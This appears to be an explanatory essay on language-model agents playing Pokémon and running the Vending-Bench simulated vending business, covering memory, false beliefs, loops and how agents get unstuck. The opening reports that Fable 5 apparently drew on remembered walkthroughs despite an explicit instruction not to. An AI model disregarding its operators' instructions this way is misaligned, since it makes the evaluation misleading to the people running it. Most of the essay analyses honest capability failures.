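By June 2026, poor vision no longer prevented a Claude model from finishing a Pokémon game. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 completed FireRed from screenshots alone. But FireRed is set in the same region as Pokémon Red, and the internet is full of walkthroughs for it. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 wrote down that it would have to collect an item called "Oak's Parcel", and it did so 141 steps before the game gave it that item, although it had been told in capital letters not to rely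 on its memory of Pokémon games.

A model that remembers the walkthrough already knows the rough route and needs its vision mainly for the next few tiles. On the same harness, Fable 5 did much worse on Pokémon Crystal, which it seemed to remember in less detail. It started the game three times and never got across Route 29, one of the first roads, in 763 steps. It correctly worked out that the ledges there can only be crossed in one direction, searched them for gaps, and recorded each failure.

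In *The Brave Wanderer*, the same blogger, qingze, gave Fable 5 a harder test, a fan-made game called Pokémon Team Rocket Edition. The game came out in January 2026, and the model's training data probably contained almost nothing about it. In 2,000 steps, Fable 5 got halfway through the first mission, which takes a person 40 to 60 minutes. It had won the first badge in FireRed and gone on to the next route in the same number of steps.

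| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress after 2,000 steps | First badge won | Middle of the first mission |
| Equivalent human play time | About 2.5 to 3 hours | About 40 to 60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Share of repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

The share of repeated screens rose only slightly, which suggests the model kept exploring rather than going around in a loop, but without much sense of where it was. Missing walkthroughs are only one possible reason. qingze acknowledged that the new game's opening maze is much harder than FireRed's first town, and that each game had only one run. The blogger plans to repeat the test on FireRed with a rearranged map. The graphics and rules would stay the same, but the routes the model remembers would be wrong.

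In the clearest failure of the run, Fable 5 recognized a Pokémon Center but did not return to it when a task called for it. At step 456, it stood in front of a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball emblem, wrote that it looked like a Pokémon Center, and continued east in search of a warehouse. At step 1,570, it accepted a task involving a chef at the island's Pokémon Center and noted this down, but then walked all the way back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes that an unexplored staircase might lead to the town.

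qingze concluded from cases like this that the bottleneck is turning pixels into a map of the surroundings, and ruled out memory as the cause. But this episode doesn't rule out memory, because the harness replaced the history with a summary every 20 steps. By step 1,570, the model could only know about the building if it had written the location down and kept it. Fable 5 did try to draw a map in its notes, using its own shorthand for doors, lanes and floor pads, but the notes didn't include the Pokémon Center it had seen more than 1,000 steps earlier.

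## Memory, notes and false beliefs

Every agent in these experiments loses most of what it has seen, as Fable 5 did in qingze's test. At any step, its information comes from four sources.

| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Recent screenshots, reasoning and results in full | Until the harness replaces the history with a summary |
| Summary | The model's short account of the deleted history | Until the next summary replaces or condenses it |
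| Notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | Until the model edits or deletes them |
| Training | General knowledge, including walkthroughs of the games | Unchanged for the whole run |

Each round of summarizing loses detail. The harness qingze built kept none of the pictures. According to Google, Gemini's harness condensed its summaries again every 1,000 steps. Gemini therefore saw events from several thousand steps earlier only as a summary of summaries, if at all.

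Knowledge from training doesn't fade, but a model can misapply it. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, but the road has the same name on both sides of Mt. Moon, so Claude sometimes looked for a nonexistent way around the cave. A comment under *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, an account of the stream from March 2025, reports that Hershey thought such knowledge often did more harm than good. He instructed Claude to distrust its instincts and rely on the memories in its context. This gives some protection against badly remembered walkthroughs, but it makes any mistake in the notes more harmful.

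### How a guess becomes a fixed belief

Here, an agent believes something if it keeps reasoning and acting as though it were true. The simplest example of a false belief comes from an early run on qingze's harness, described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. A small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, presumably after some button presses had no effect, which usually happens because of a wall or an open menu. The model relied on the note rather than the live screen for more than 1,800 steps, until the blogger abandoned the run.

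This begins when the model guesses at an explanation for something odd. It writes the guess down, often without the reasons for it or any sign of doubt. The harness then deletes the history, including the evidence of how weak the guess was. When the model rereads the note, it can't tell the guess from something it had carefully checked. It interprets the next screen in light of the note and writes that interpretation down too. After a while the notes seem to contain several confirmations, which all go back to the same guess.

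After the failed run, qingze added a rule telling the model to treat its notes as past guesses and to test any claim that it is stuck or that the game has frozen. Fable 5 played under this rule and had no breakdown of this kind. But it is a far stronger model than the one that failed, so it is unclear how much the rule helped.

The notes can also mislead an agent even when everything in them is true. One viewer noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was drawn to places that appeared often in its notes. This hinders exploration, which depends on trying less familiar places. In Mt. Moon, it once reached a ladder it had rarely found before, but immediately decided to run back to another ladder, which it had seen hundreds of times, to check where that one went.

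The bias is damaging because agents write at length about their failures and very little about their quick successes. An agent stuck in a dead end for ten hours can keep writing about it the whole time, but it may not write a single line about a corridor it walks through once without trouble. If the agent then takes frequent mention as a sign of importance, it goes back to where it failed. The Pokémon Center that Fable 5 forgot fits this pattern, since the model had walked past it without difficulty.

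Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar problem with its context window. When its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the model tended to repeat actions from it instead of making new plans. Google calls the observation anecdotal, and nobody has published a count of how often this happened with Claude's notes either. Both reports suggest that keeping more history can make a loop worse if most of it is failed attempts.

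A correct note doesn't always help. Claude recorded that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through a wall on the eastern side of Mt. Moon, but tried the wall again whenever it came into view.

### Claude's first public run

The first run to attract a large audience ended in Cerulean City. According to a viewer, Claude's notes were by then almost entirely false, both about how far it had got in the game and about how to get further. They led it to explore the city's southern wall over and over. During the run, the operator said that "some runs just are cursed" and set up a poll on whether to start again.

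This is probably the same run that ended because Claude never worked out that it had to talk to Bill. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* counts that run as the second, but treats the one before it as little more than a test. If they are the same run, the false notes help to explain why Claude failed to find Bill. He lives north of the city, and Claude had no reason to look for him there while it believed the way forward was south.

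*The Blackout Strategy*, a blog post written while the next run was under way, lists other false beliefs Claude held at some point. It looked for an underground passage that did not exist, and it decided that Cerulean's bike shop was a hub connecting different parts of the town. Each of these would be easy to correct on its own, but once most of the notes are false, the model has little left to check a claim against, and the false entries support one another. Starting a new run with empty notes was reasonable, even though Claude lost all its progress.

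### The deleted Mt. Moon notes

For the next run, Hershey gave Claude a better memory system. The model could now keep separate text files for short-term and long-term use, rather than one set of notes under fixed headings. It could edit these files and put them away when it had finished with an area. The system improved Claude's navigation, according to the March 2025 account, but it also made a new kind of error possible.

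After about 25 hours in the Mt. Moon cave, Claude's whole team fainted in a battle, and the game sent it back to the Pokémon Center outside the entrance. Claude concluded that it had come out on the far side. It added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the route through the cave.

The model had enough information to avoid this mistake. It had not yet reached any Pokémon Center beyond the cave, so the game could not have returned it to one there. The road's name did not help, because the road is called Route 4 on both sides of the cave.

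The false entry then led Claude to misread what happened next. When it found its way back into Mt. Moon, which was what it needed to do, it concluded that it had gone backwards and tried to leave the way it had come. It let its team faint on purpose to get out, and treated every return to the Pokémon Center as a success. In its reasoning, it called a nonexistent route around the cave "verified". *The Blackout Strategy* adds that the critic, a second model call that reviewed Claude's notes, strongly supported the belief that Claude had already passed the cave. A reviewer that relies on the same notes can easily repeat their errors.

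When Claude deleted the notes, it lost its record of which tunnels it had tried, along with text that might have reminded it that the search was unfinished. A year later, Opus 4.6 similarly deleted its useful description of the floor switches in Victory Road. An agent has to delete some notes or it will have too many to use, but it can only choose well if it knows whether a task is over.

Claude took about 69 hours to get through the cave with the new memory system, compared with 78 in the previous run without it. *The Blackout Strategy* concludes that the system helped a little overall but also created unforeseen problems. With only one run for each setup, even the small improvement could be luck.

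Hershey still saw progress, because such errors didn't last as long as before. He told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would act on a mistaken guess for hours, whereas earlier models would have done so more or less forever.

### False goals in Gemini's context

Gemini 2.5 Pro had no notes file in its first runs, but it developed the same kind of fixed belief. Its harness kept a list of three main goals and others for exploration, preparation and backup plans. The goals and the summaries stayed in the context after the detailed history disappeared, so a mistake in either could last as long as one in written notes.

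The best-documented case is Gemini's search for an item that does not exist in the game it was playing. In Pokémon Red and Blue, a thirsty guard blocks a road until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In the remake FireRed, he wants a special item called Tea instead. Gemini was playing Blue, but at several points it became convinced that it needed the Tea. Google reports that it spent "many, many hours" trying to find the Tea or give it to the guard.

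Nothing in the game could directly disprove this belief, because whenever Gemini failed to find the Tea in one place, it could keep searching elsewhere. A false belief about what was behind a particular door would have been much easier to test.

Google calls the general problem "context poisoning". False information about the game gets into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summaries. Correcting one part isn't enough, because the model reads the same claim in another and may restore it. In one of Google's examples, Gemini planned to walk into a house and out again, hoping a guard would move. Google says that such errors can take a very long time to undo, and that the second copy of Gemini that reviewed the run every 25 steps sometimes contributed to them.

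For the second full run, Zhang instructed Gemini to play as someone completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google thinks this at least partly worked, since the model avoided several mistakes that came from other Pokémon games. The instruction may also have kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few important places. The second run took half as long as the first, but it also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, so the speedup can't be attributed to the instruction.

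### Silph Co.

Opus 4.5 searched Silph Co. for weeks to find the Card Key, which opens the doors inside the building. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. Like other items, it appears on screen as a small ball, so the model could not tell by looking that it was a key.

Opus 4.5 was more convinced than any other Claude model that items on the ground were worthless. Two weeks into the search, it still ruled them out as what it needed, and it walked next to them without picking them up. Although the harness put a small text label on people and objects, the model often overlooked the Card Key, and when it noticed the key, it tended to dismiss it as an unimportant character.

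The size of the building made this worse, because Opus 4.5 kept losing track of its search. Even perfect records would not have led it directly to the key, because it would have marked the right room as searched and empty. But good records might have shown that it had ruled out every other place and should question its assumption about items next.

Nobody who described the episode reports where the assumption came from. If it was in the notes, deleting one line might have saved weeks. But the model may have kept making the assumption out of habit, in which case clearing the notes would have changed nothing. Opus 4.6 also paid little attention to items, which suggests the two models shared a habit. Viewers could see no reason why Opus 4.5 finally picked up the key, so the end of the search doesn't show which explanation is right.

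### The Pokémon Mansion on Cinnabar Island

Opus 4.5 was stuck in the Mansion for even longer. It had to find the Secret Key to the seventh gym there, but could not work out which switch positions went with which barriers. It kept making mistakes about this and writing them down.

Notes work poorly for this kind of puzzle unless the model writes them carefully. A note that the eastern tunnel of a cave is a dead end stays true, but a note that a barrier in the Mansion is closed may become false as soon as the player presses a switch. The note is useful later only if it includes the switch positions at the time and the model knows the current ones. If the model presses a switch and the harness replaces the history before the model has recorded the change, even a correct note can lead the model to a wrong conclusion.

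An agent that does not understand this will find that its notes contradict one another. It may then "correct" an entry that was right for a different switch position. Viewers' descriptions fit this explanation but don't include the notes, so it remains a plausible guess. The viewer who recounted the run compared the eventual discovery of the key to monkeys finally typing Shakespeare, and saw no sign that the model had solved the puzzle.

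Gemini 2.5 Pro got through the same building. Its harness recorded explored tiles automatically and read each tile's type from the game's memory, so the model did not have to keep that part of the record.

### When notes worked

Between Silph Co. and the Mansion, Opus 4.5 did well on the same harness in the Safari Zone, which viewers had feared more than either. Each visit allows only 500 paces, and the player must cross four connected areas to reach the important items. Opus 4.5 searched them methodically, kept good notes between visits, and got SURF after about 8,000 steps, a fourteenth of the number it took in the Mansion.

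When the agent had to go back for the gold teeth much later, it used its stored notes to find them. The harness had long since deleted the history of the first visit, so the notes preserved information the agent would otherwise have lost.

Gemini needed 17 visits to collect both items in its first run and five in its second. Visits can't be converted into steps, so the two models can't be ranked on these figures. But the zone takes several attempts even for an agent with more help, so an agent has to carry over what it learned from one visit to the next.

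The Safari Zone has a fixed layout, so a route that worked once will work again. This probably explains much of the contrast with the Mansion. Viewers noticed that elsewhere in its run, too, Opus 4.5 could usually repeat something if it had written down how it did it. Fable 5's notes were just as useful in FireRed, where it wrote down early on that ledges can only be crossed downwards. That line stayed in its notes through dozens of summaries, and the model never tried to climb a ledge again.

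Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote notes diligently but seemed to read them only now and then, so viewers speculated about which part it would look at next. It also rarely referred to anything more than a few messages back, even when the text was still in its context window. Opus 4.5 was much better at both. It could keep a coherent account of roughly the last 15 minutes, and it consulted its own instructions when it returned to a place.

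The content of the notes also improved. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* compares two models after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in the second town and had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar-like Pokémon. It recorded what characters said instead of what mattered. Opus 4.6 had earned three badges and kept ten files sorted into folders, including one with lessons it had drawn from its own failures.

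The better notes don't fully explain the three badges, because Opus 4.6 also had better vision and reasoning. Tidy notes don't guarantee progress, either. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it praised the model for writing a "Navigation Guide" while playing Pokémon, but Opus 4 got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tests outside Pokémon better separate the effect of notes from the effect of the model. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, Anthropic found that a folder for notes raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. The model stayed the same, so the gain came from the notes. Newer models evidently get more out of the same kind of memory. On the related test BrowseComp, giving Sonnet 4.5 more room to summarize its history did not change its score of 43%, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84% with the same setup. Anthropic also reports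 that stored notes improved Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire, a card game, three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's.

### The comparison with amnesia

The viewer who described Opus 4.5's run compared the model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and has to write everything down. The March 2025 account had already reminded one reader of *Memento*, a film about a man with this condition, and that reader considered the memory problem the main obstacle to faster progress.

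The comparison is accurate about how much Opus 4.5 depended on its notes. A single false line could delay it for days, and a good one let it play almost like a person. This dependence is also why the model could not remember having been wrong about something before.

The comparison with amnesia is less accurate about skills. People with this kind of amnesia can often still learn a skill by practice, even if they don't remember practicing, but the Pokémon agents can't. As one commenter pointed out, walking around soon becomes automatic for a human player, so the one thing that keeps failing stands out. Claude still reasons its way through every few tiles at the end of a run.

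Some of the models' worst mistakes began with a wrong judgment, made while they still had the recent past available word for word. Forgetting then made these errors last longer. Right after losing a battle, Claude decided that it had cleared Mt. Moon. Gemini's mistaken idea about the Tea came from its training, not from forgetting. In Vending-Bench, too, the models' breakdowns showed no clear connection with when their context windows filled up.

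The same viewer expected future Claude models to have the same problem unless someone finds a better way for them to remember or to keep learning while in use. At present, a model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed during a run. One reader named fixed weights and the lack of long-term memory among the biggest reasons language models are more impressive than useful.

This claim has not held up if it meant that nothing else would help. Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red with fixed weights, as did the Gemini and GPT models that finished before it. Other commenters had suggested training models to manage their notes well, and the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's files and Opus 4.6's shows how much note-keeping could improve without any learning during the run.

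A fresh start can also help. Anthropic distinguishes between summarizing the history so the same agent can continue and clearing the context completely, with a structured handover to a new agent. Clearing the context removes misleading history, but it would not have helped Claude in Mt. Moon if the handover had included "cleared Mt. Moon". A commenter on *The Blackout Strategy* proposed showing the current plan to a copy of Claude that had seen almost none of the context and asking it whether the plan made sense. That copy would not have read the false notes, but it would still have the same training, so it might well approve of looking for the Tea.

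Updating an agent's weights during use would probably help most with things that are hard to put into words, such as what an item looks like. Saved screenshots partly served this purpose for Opus 4.7. But an agent could also learn its own false conclusions this way. If Claude had been able to update its weights in Mt. Moon, it might have learned that it had already got through the cave, and nobody could have corrected that by deleting a line from a file.

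## Noticing failure and changing course

To get unstuck, an agent has to notice that its actions aren't changing anything, find the wrong assumption, think of something else to try, and stay with the new plan long enough for it to work. Failures at these stages look similar on a livestream, because the character keeps walking around the same cave, but they need different remedies. For example, telling a model that it is going in circles won't help if it has already noticed this but can't produce a new plan.

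The table places each episode at the stage that seems to have held the agent up longest, though several involve more than one.

| What the agent failed to do | Episode | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that nothing had changed | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at Mt. Moon | Counted every return to the same Pokémon Center as progress |
| Find the wrong assumption | Opus 4.5 at Erika's gym | Looked for a way in through the walls and roof |
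| Find the wrong assumption | Opus 4.5 in Silph Co. | Never questioned its belief that items on the ground were worthless |
| Find the wrong assumption | Opus 4.5 in the Pokémon Mansion | Could not tell which of its notes about the barriers were wrong |
| Find the wrong assumption | Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Tea | Kept searching for an item that was not in the game |
| Think of an alternative | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Bill | Suspected that the game was broken but kept entering the same buildings |
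| Think of an alternative | Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Cycling Road | Took four hours to think of the move that freed it |
| Stay with the new plan | Opus 4.6 in Victory Road | Proposed looking for the switch, then got distracted by a ladder |
| Stay with the new plan | Opus 4.7 in Rock Tunnel | Left to fetch a move it did not need |

### Two long stays in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon has only a few levels and a few trainers. According to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet walked in loops there, tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inched along solid walls looking for exits. It also kept choosing a short dead-end route over the longer route out.

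Accounts of the cave give different hours and run numbers, mainly because Claude got stuck there in two public runs. In the earlier run, Claude was stuck for 78 hours until it found the right ladder. Landymore's *One of the World’s Most Advanced AI Agents Is Completely Stuck* evidently describes the same stay, which it puts at nearly 80 hours. In the later run, different viewers counted 68 or 69 hours in and around the cave. *The Blackout Strategy* gives consistent figures of a little over three days for the earlier stay and a little under three for the later one.

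Engadget and *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, which includes an early test run, call the later run the third. *The Blackout Strategy* counts only the two streamed runs and calls it the second.

The later run took about 12,000 steps in its first 48 hours, or 250 an hour. At that rate, 69 hours is roughly 17,000 steps.

The two stays were similar in length, but in the earlier run Claude was lost inside the cave, while in the later one it spent much of its time outside, looking for a way around.

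### The blackout strategy

A player "blacks out" when their whole team faints. Claude's first blackout in the later stay was an accident, but it left Claude convinced that it was past Mt. Moon and that an open path must lead from the Pokémon Center to Cerulean City.

Claude then repeated the same cycle. It walked along the walls outside looking for the path, wandered back into the cave, and blacked out on purpose to get out again. It wrote this plan in a file called "mt_moon_blackout_strategy", which it followed over all its other files. By the time *The Blackout Strategy* appeared, Claude had gone through the cycle at least eight times in a row. Each blackout costs half the player's money, so eight of them leave less than 0.5% of it unless the player earns more in between.

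Claude also lost progress in some of these blackouts. A viewer noticed that it was sometimes well on the way to the exit when it gave up and let its team faint. About 44 hours passed between the first, accidental blackout and Claude's arrival in Cerulean City.

Claude had trouble noticing the failure because part of the plan worked. The blackouts were supposed to get it out of the cave, and they did every time. Only the next part, reaching the city, failed, and that took time to become clear because not having found a path yet didn't mean there was none. If Claude had written down that it should reach the city within 200 steps of waking up, it would have had a clear test.

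*The Blackout Strategy* compares this to greedy hill-climbing, a search method that always takes whichever step looks like an improvement. Such a search can end on top of a small hill, where every step leads down, even if a much higher hill is nearby. Some viewers called the blackouts ominous and saw them as misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues something other than what its makers intended. The post rightly rejects this, since Claude was still trying to reach Cerulean City. Engadget listed the blackouts among Claude's more novel solutions, but although they got Claude out of the cave, they always returned it to the side it had come from.

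Gemini 2.5 Pro also blacked out deliberately. Google reports that false information in its context could lead it to do this when it could have tried to walk out.

### How the critic ended the loop

One viewer put Claude's chances of questioning its belief at "basically zero". The viewer thought Claude might go through the exit by accident but would never work out what it had been doing wrong. Then the critic pointed out that Claude was in a loop, and Claude decided to go through the cave after all.

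The same critic had earlier supported the belief that Claude was past Mt. Moon. It may have recognized the problem this time because the strategy file and recent summaries were enough to show that Claude kept blacking out on purpose. Working out which side of the cave Claude was on had required a reliable record of the journey, and the notes were wrong about that. One viewer also thought the critic's instructions specifically included looking out for loops.

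The critic therefore helped Claude notice that it was stuck, but it is unclear whether Claude ever found its mistake or just tried something else. Trying something else can be enough in a cave with few places to go, but it would not have helped much in Silph Co., where Opus 4.5 could check floor after floor without questioning its assumption about items. The critic's success is also only one case, and Claude had got out of the cave in the earlier run by finding a ladder.

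More random exploration seems like it would have helped Claude in Mt. Moon, but much of the game requires long sequences of actions that a random player would almost never complete. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* originally reported that a program pressing random buttons had finished the game. Readers pointed out that the attempts had involved human help and that a purely random player would take an absurd amount of time. The author kept the narrower claim that Claude would have done better with more random exploration.

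### How much a remembered failure should change a belief

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why an agent has to remember its failures. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a wall has a hidden passage. If the passage exists, each search has a 50% chance of finding it.

If 60 of 100 such walls have a passage, and searching each wall once finds 30 of the passages, then 30 of the remaining 70 walls have one. After one failed search, the agent should therefore think a passage is 43% likely. A second search finds another 15 passages, so 15 of the remaining 55 walls have one, or 27%. After a third failed search, the chance of a passage is 16%.

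| Failed searches so far | Belief, if the agent remembers them | Chance that the next search succeeds | Belief, if the agent forgets them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 1 | 43% | 21% | 60% |
| 2 | 27% | 14% | 60% |
| 3 | 16% | 8% | 60% |

An agent that forgets each search stays at 60%, so the wall seems as promising the tenth time as the first. Starting out certain causes the same problem even if the agent remembers every search, because failed searches can't lower a belief of 100%. Claude was close to certain outside Mt. Moon, where it had recorded a nonexistent route as verified.

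Poor vision makes each failure less informative. If a search would find an existing passage only 10% of the time, three failed searches lower the agent's belief that the passage exists from 60% to 52%. An agent that often overlooks things therefore has some reason to look again.

The calculation also assumes that each search is independent of the earlier ones. In Silph Co. the searches weren't independent, because Opus 4.5 usually missed the Card Key for the same reason. When that happens, the agent should change how it searches, even if it is right to keep searching the same building.

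Human players don't do this arithmetic, but they get bored, and boredom works as a rough count of failures. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* was struck that Claude would stand still, think at length, move one square up, think again and move one square down. A person would have lost patience and run as far as possible in every direction. The reader wondered whether some equivalent of boredom would help a model avoid loops. Another viewer had attributed Claude's repeated attempts on the eastern wall in Mt. Moon to a lack of impatience. A harness could count failures for the model if it could tell which attempts were really the same.

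### Gemini's "panic"

Gemini 2.5 Pro played worse when its Pokémon were low on hit points or had nearly used up their moves, a pattern Google calls "agent panic". In these situations, the model's reasoning repeatedly returned to the need to heal immediately or escape from the dungeon, often by using DIG or an Escape Rope.

During some of these stretches, Gemini stopped using its pathfinder, a second copy of the model with special instructions for planning routes. The tool was still available, and the team needed a short route to safety most of all. In terms of the four stages, Gemini had noticed the problem but overlooked one of its best options.

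"Panic" describes the text the model wrote and how it played, and Google says only that the model simulates panic. Twitch viewers saw this often enough to recognize it as it happened. But Google describes the drop in reasoning as an observation and gives no figures comparing how often Gemini used the pathfinder when its team was healthy and when it was weak.

That comparison matters because models also neglect useful tools at other times. *Research Notes* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever used a navigation tool after the experimenter switched it on, even though there was no danger to explain this. Some of Gemini's lapses may have been similar.

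If the effect is real, the model's own text could be part of the cause, though this is only a guess. A model reads its recent reasoning before each decision, so several urgent lines about healing may make another one more likely and leave less attention for anything else. A reader of *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reported something similar from a test of computer tasks, in which agents acted less rationally when they had a deadline.

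### Finding a new idea and sticking to it

Gemini's best-documented escape was on the Cycling Road, a slope that pushes the character south. Two of its tiles are blocked on every side except the north. A human player can get out by pressing the buttons quickly, but Gemini could not because the harness put a delay between presses. It spent four hours trying to walk out and using an Escape Rope and DIG, neither of which works there. It finally escaped with FLY, a move that carries the player to any town they have already visited.

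Noticing the problem was easy because the character stayed on the same tile and every attempt failed. Google considers the solution especially impressive because players of the ordinary game never face this trap, so Gemini could not have memorized a solution from something it read. But FLY is a common way to travel, and Gemini took four hours to connect it with the problem.

A lost battle can be just as clear a signal. In one run, Gemini chose Charmander, a Fire-type Pokémon, and lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses Water types. It then spent more than 24 hours raising a Pikachu and a Bellsprout, both strong against Water, by about 25 levels in total, and won the rematch. Gemini got through all four stages in this case. Each training fight made the team stronger, even though a full day of repetitive fights may have looked like a loop.

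Mazes are harder in this respect, because the right route may lead away from the goal for a long time. Google calls a puzzle a "topological trap" when the goal looks close but the player can only reach it by a detour. In the arrow-tile puzzle in the Team Rocket Hideout, for example, the staircase lies to the south, but the player has to go the long way around. In a Victory Road puzzle, the player must push a boulder from the upper right to the upper left and ignore the ladders and exits to the south.

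Gemini's pathfinder could solve that arrow-tile puzzle in one attempt if it received the whole puzzle at once and the description wasn't too long, so the model could plan the detour. But when it played a few moves at a time, it had a chance at every step to abandon the detour and head straight for the goal.

Claude had similar trouble. A viewer described it searching for days for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles in that direction. It could also undo its own progress. GamesRadar's *An AI's mission to 'teach' itself Pokemon Red* reports that Claude got out of Cerulean City after tens of hours, then jumped down a ledge to talk to someone and ended up straight back in the city.

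### When to stay and when to leave

Leaving a puzzle can also take effort. In the made-up example, suppose the agent could try something else that has a 20% chance of success and takes as much effort as one search. It should switch after the second failure, when another search has only a 14% chance. But if getting to the alternative takes the same effort again, the agent would spend two searches' worth of effort on a 20% chance, or 10% per search. It should then search a third time before leaving. An agent that forgets its failures never switches, because it always expects the next search to have a 30% chance.

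Opus 4.7 often changed course without gaining much. When it struggled in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get FLASH, a move that lights the cave up. A human player needs the light, but the harness already showed Claude which tiles it could walk on. One viewer thought Opus 4.7 was having no more trouble there than earlier models had and should have kept going. Opus 4.7 also went back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time.

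Opus 4.7's readiness to change its approach also helped when it stayed inside a puzzle. Trying a different push on a boulder takes a few steps, whereas leaving the dungeon means walking out and back and perhaps solving the earlier parts again. Some puzzles are also self-contained, so nothing elsewhere in the game can make them easier.

DIG makes this worse because leaving takes a single move and the setback only becomes clear afterwards. Earlier Claude models tended to use it when they were confused, which is when they were least able to judge whether leaving was wise. Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that knew DIG, so its run doesn't show whether it would have made the same mistake.

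Opus 4.5's run is the main argument for persisting. The model got out of both Silph Co. and the Pokémon Mansion after viewers had given up on it. One follower of the run concluded that persistence is very effective, and thought a person who played as badly would have quit long before.

The four Claude models before Opus 4.5 were just as persistent, but they never got past the Hideout and Erika's gym. Opus 4.5 got into the gym only after it had given up, done something else and come back. In Silph Co., persistence worked because the model's behavior varied a little from trip to trip, and on one trip it happened to pick up the key. More time would not have helped an agent that did exactly the same thing on every trip.

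Persisting also had few consequences, because the run had no deadline and Anthropic supplied the tokens. An agent that had to pay for its tokens would need a much better reason to stay in one building for 112,000 steps.

### Evidence that newer models leave loops sooner

Viewers generally think, mostly from impressions, that newer Claude models get out of loops faster. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* says that Opus 4.5 is better at noticing when events repeat within its context window, but that this is hard to quantify. The viewer who wrote it later thought Opus 4.7 had improved further, though it seemed a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6. Hershey had earlier said something similar about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that came up with the blackout strategy.

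The step counts are firmer evidence. Opus 4.5 got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's later stay there lasted roughly 17,000. But Opus 4.5 also had better vision and kept better notes, so it may have got stuck in fewer loops without getting out of each one any faster. It then spent more than six times as long in the Pokémon Mansion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in Mt. Moon.

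A viewer plotted when Opus 4.7 first entered and last left each dungeon. The model completed other tasks between those two points more often than in other runs. This supports the impression that Opus 4.7 switched tasks more, but it doesn't show how many failures came before each switch or whether switching was a good idea.

According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the time Opus 4.7 finished the game, the stream's harness no longer had a critic, a second model used to flag when the player was in a loop. Opus 4.7 therefore got out of every stuck state without that help.

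Fable 5 had no critic in that blogger's own test either, but it kept making progress for all 2,000 steps, although it retried some walls it should have remembered. Its instructions partly substituted for a critic, since they required it to compare each new screen with what it had expected and to try a genuinely different approach after a few failures. Fable 5 got through Viridian Forest, where, according to Engadget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got stuck for days. But the test ended on the road to Mt. Moon, before any of the later obstacles. Fable 5 completed FireRed in Anthropic's own run, but the company published no step count, so it is unknown how long the model was stuck along the way.

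## Spirals in a simulated vending business

The Pokémon agents mostly got stuck in loops. The best-documented spirals come from Andon Labs' simulated vending business, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). It uses easy tasks to test whether a model stays on course separately from whether it can do hard things.

### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine, which has twelve slots. It looks up products and wholesalers with a search engine and emails the wholesalers. If an address belongs to a real company, another language model, GPT-4o, writes the reply overnight, using what the search engine finds about that company. To order, the agent must send product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods arrive a few days later, and the agent gets an email once they are in storage.

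Goods in storage earn nothing until they are in the machine, and the agent cannot put them there itself. It has to instruct a sub-agent, a second agent that stands in for a human worker. The sub-agent can stock the machine, set prices, collect the cash and count the remaining stock.

The simulation uses a formula in place of customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of -2, for example, a price 10% above the reference price would cut sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather, increases them for a good variety of products, and adds some randomness.

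Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can skip to the next morning. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Unlike the Pokémon harnesses, this one doesn't summarize older text, so the oldest text drops out. The agent can keep notes in a scratchpad, in a set of labeled entries, and in a searchable database. When the agent replies without using a tool, the harness sends a fixed sentence telling it to continue its mission.

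A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold goods valued at cost. Backlund and Petersson planned five runs per model. Most runs used around 25 million tokens.

### Good averages and bad runs

The table shows the results, along with those of one person who did the same task.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
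|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one session) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |
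| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 16% |

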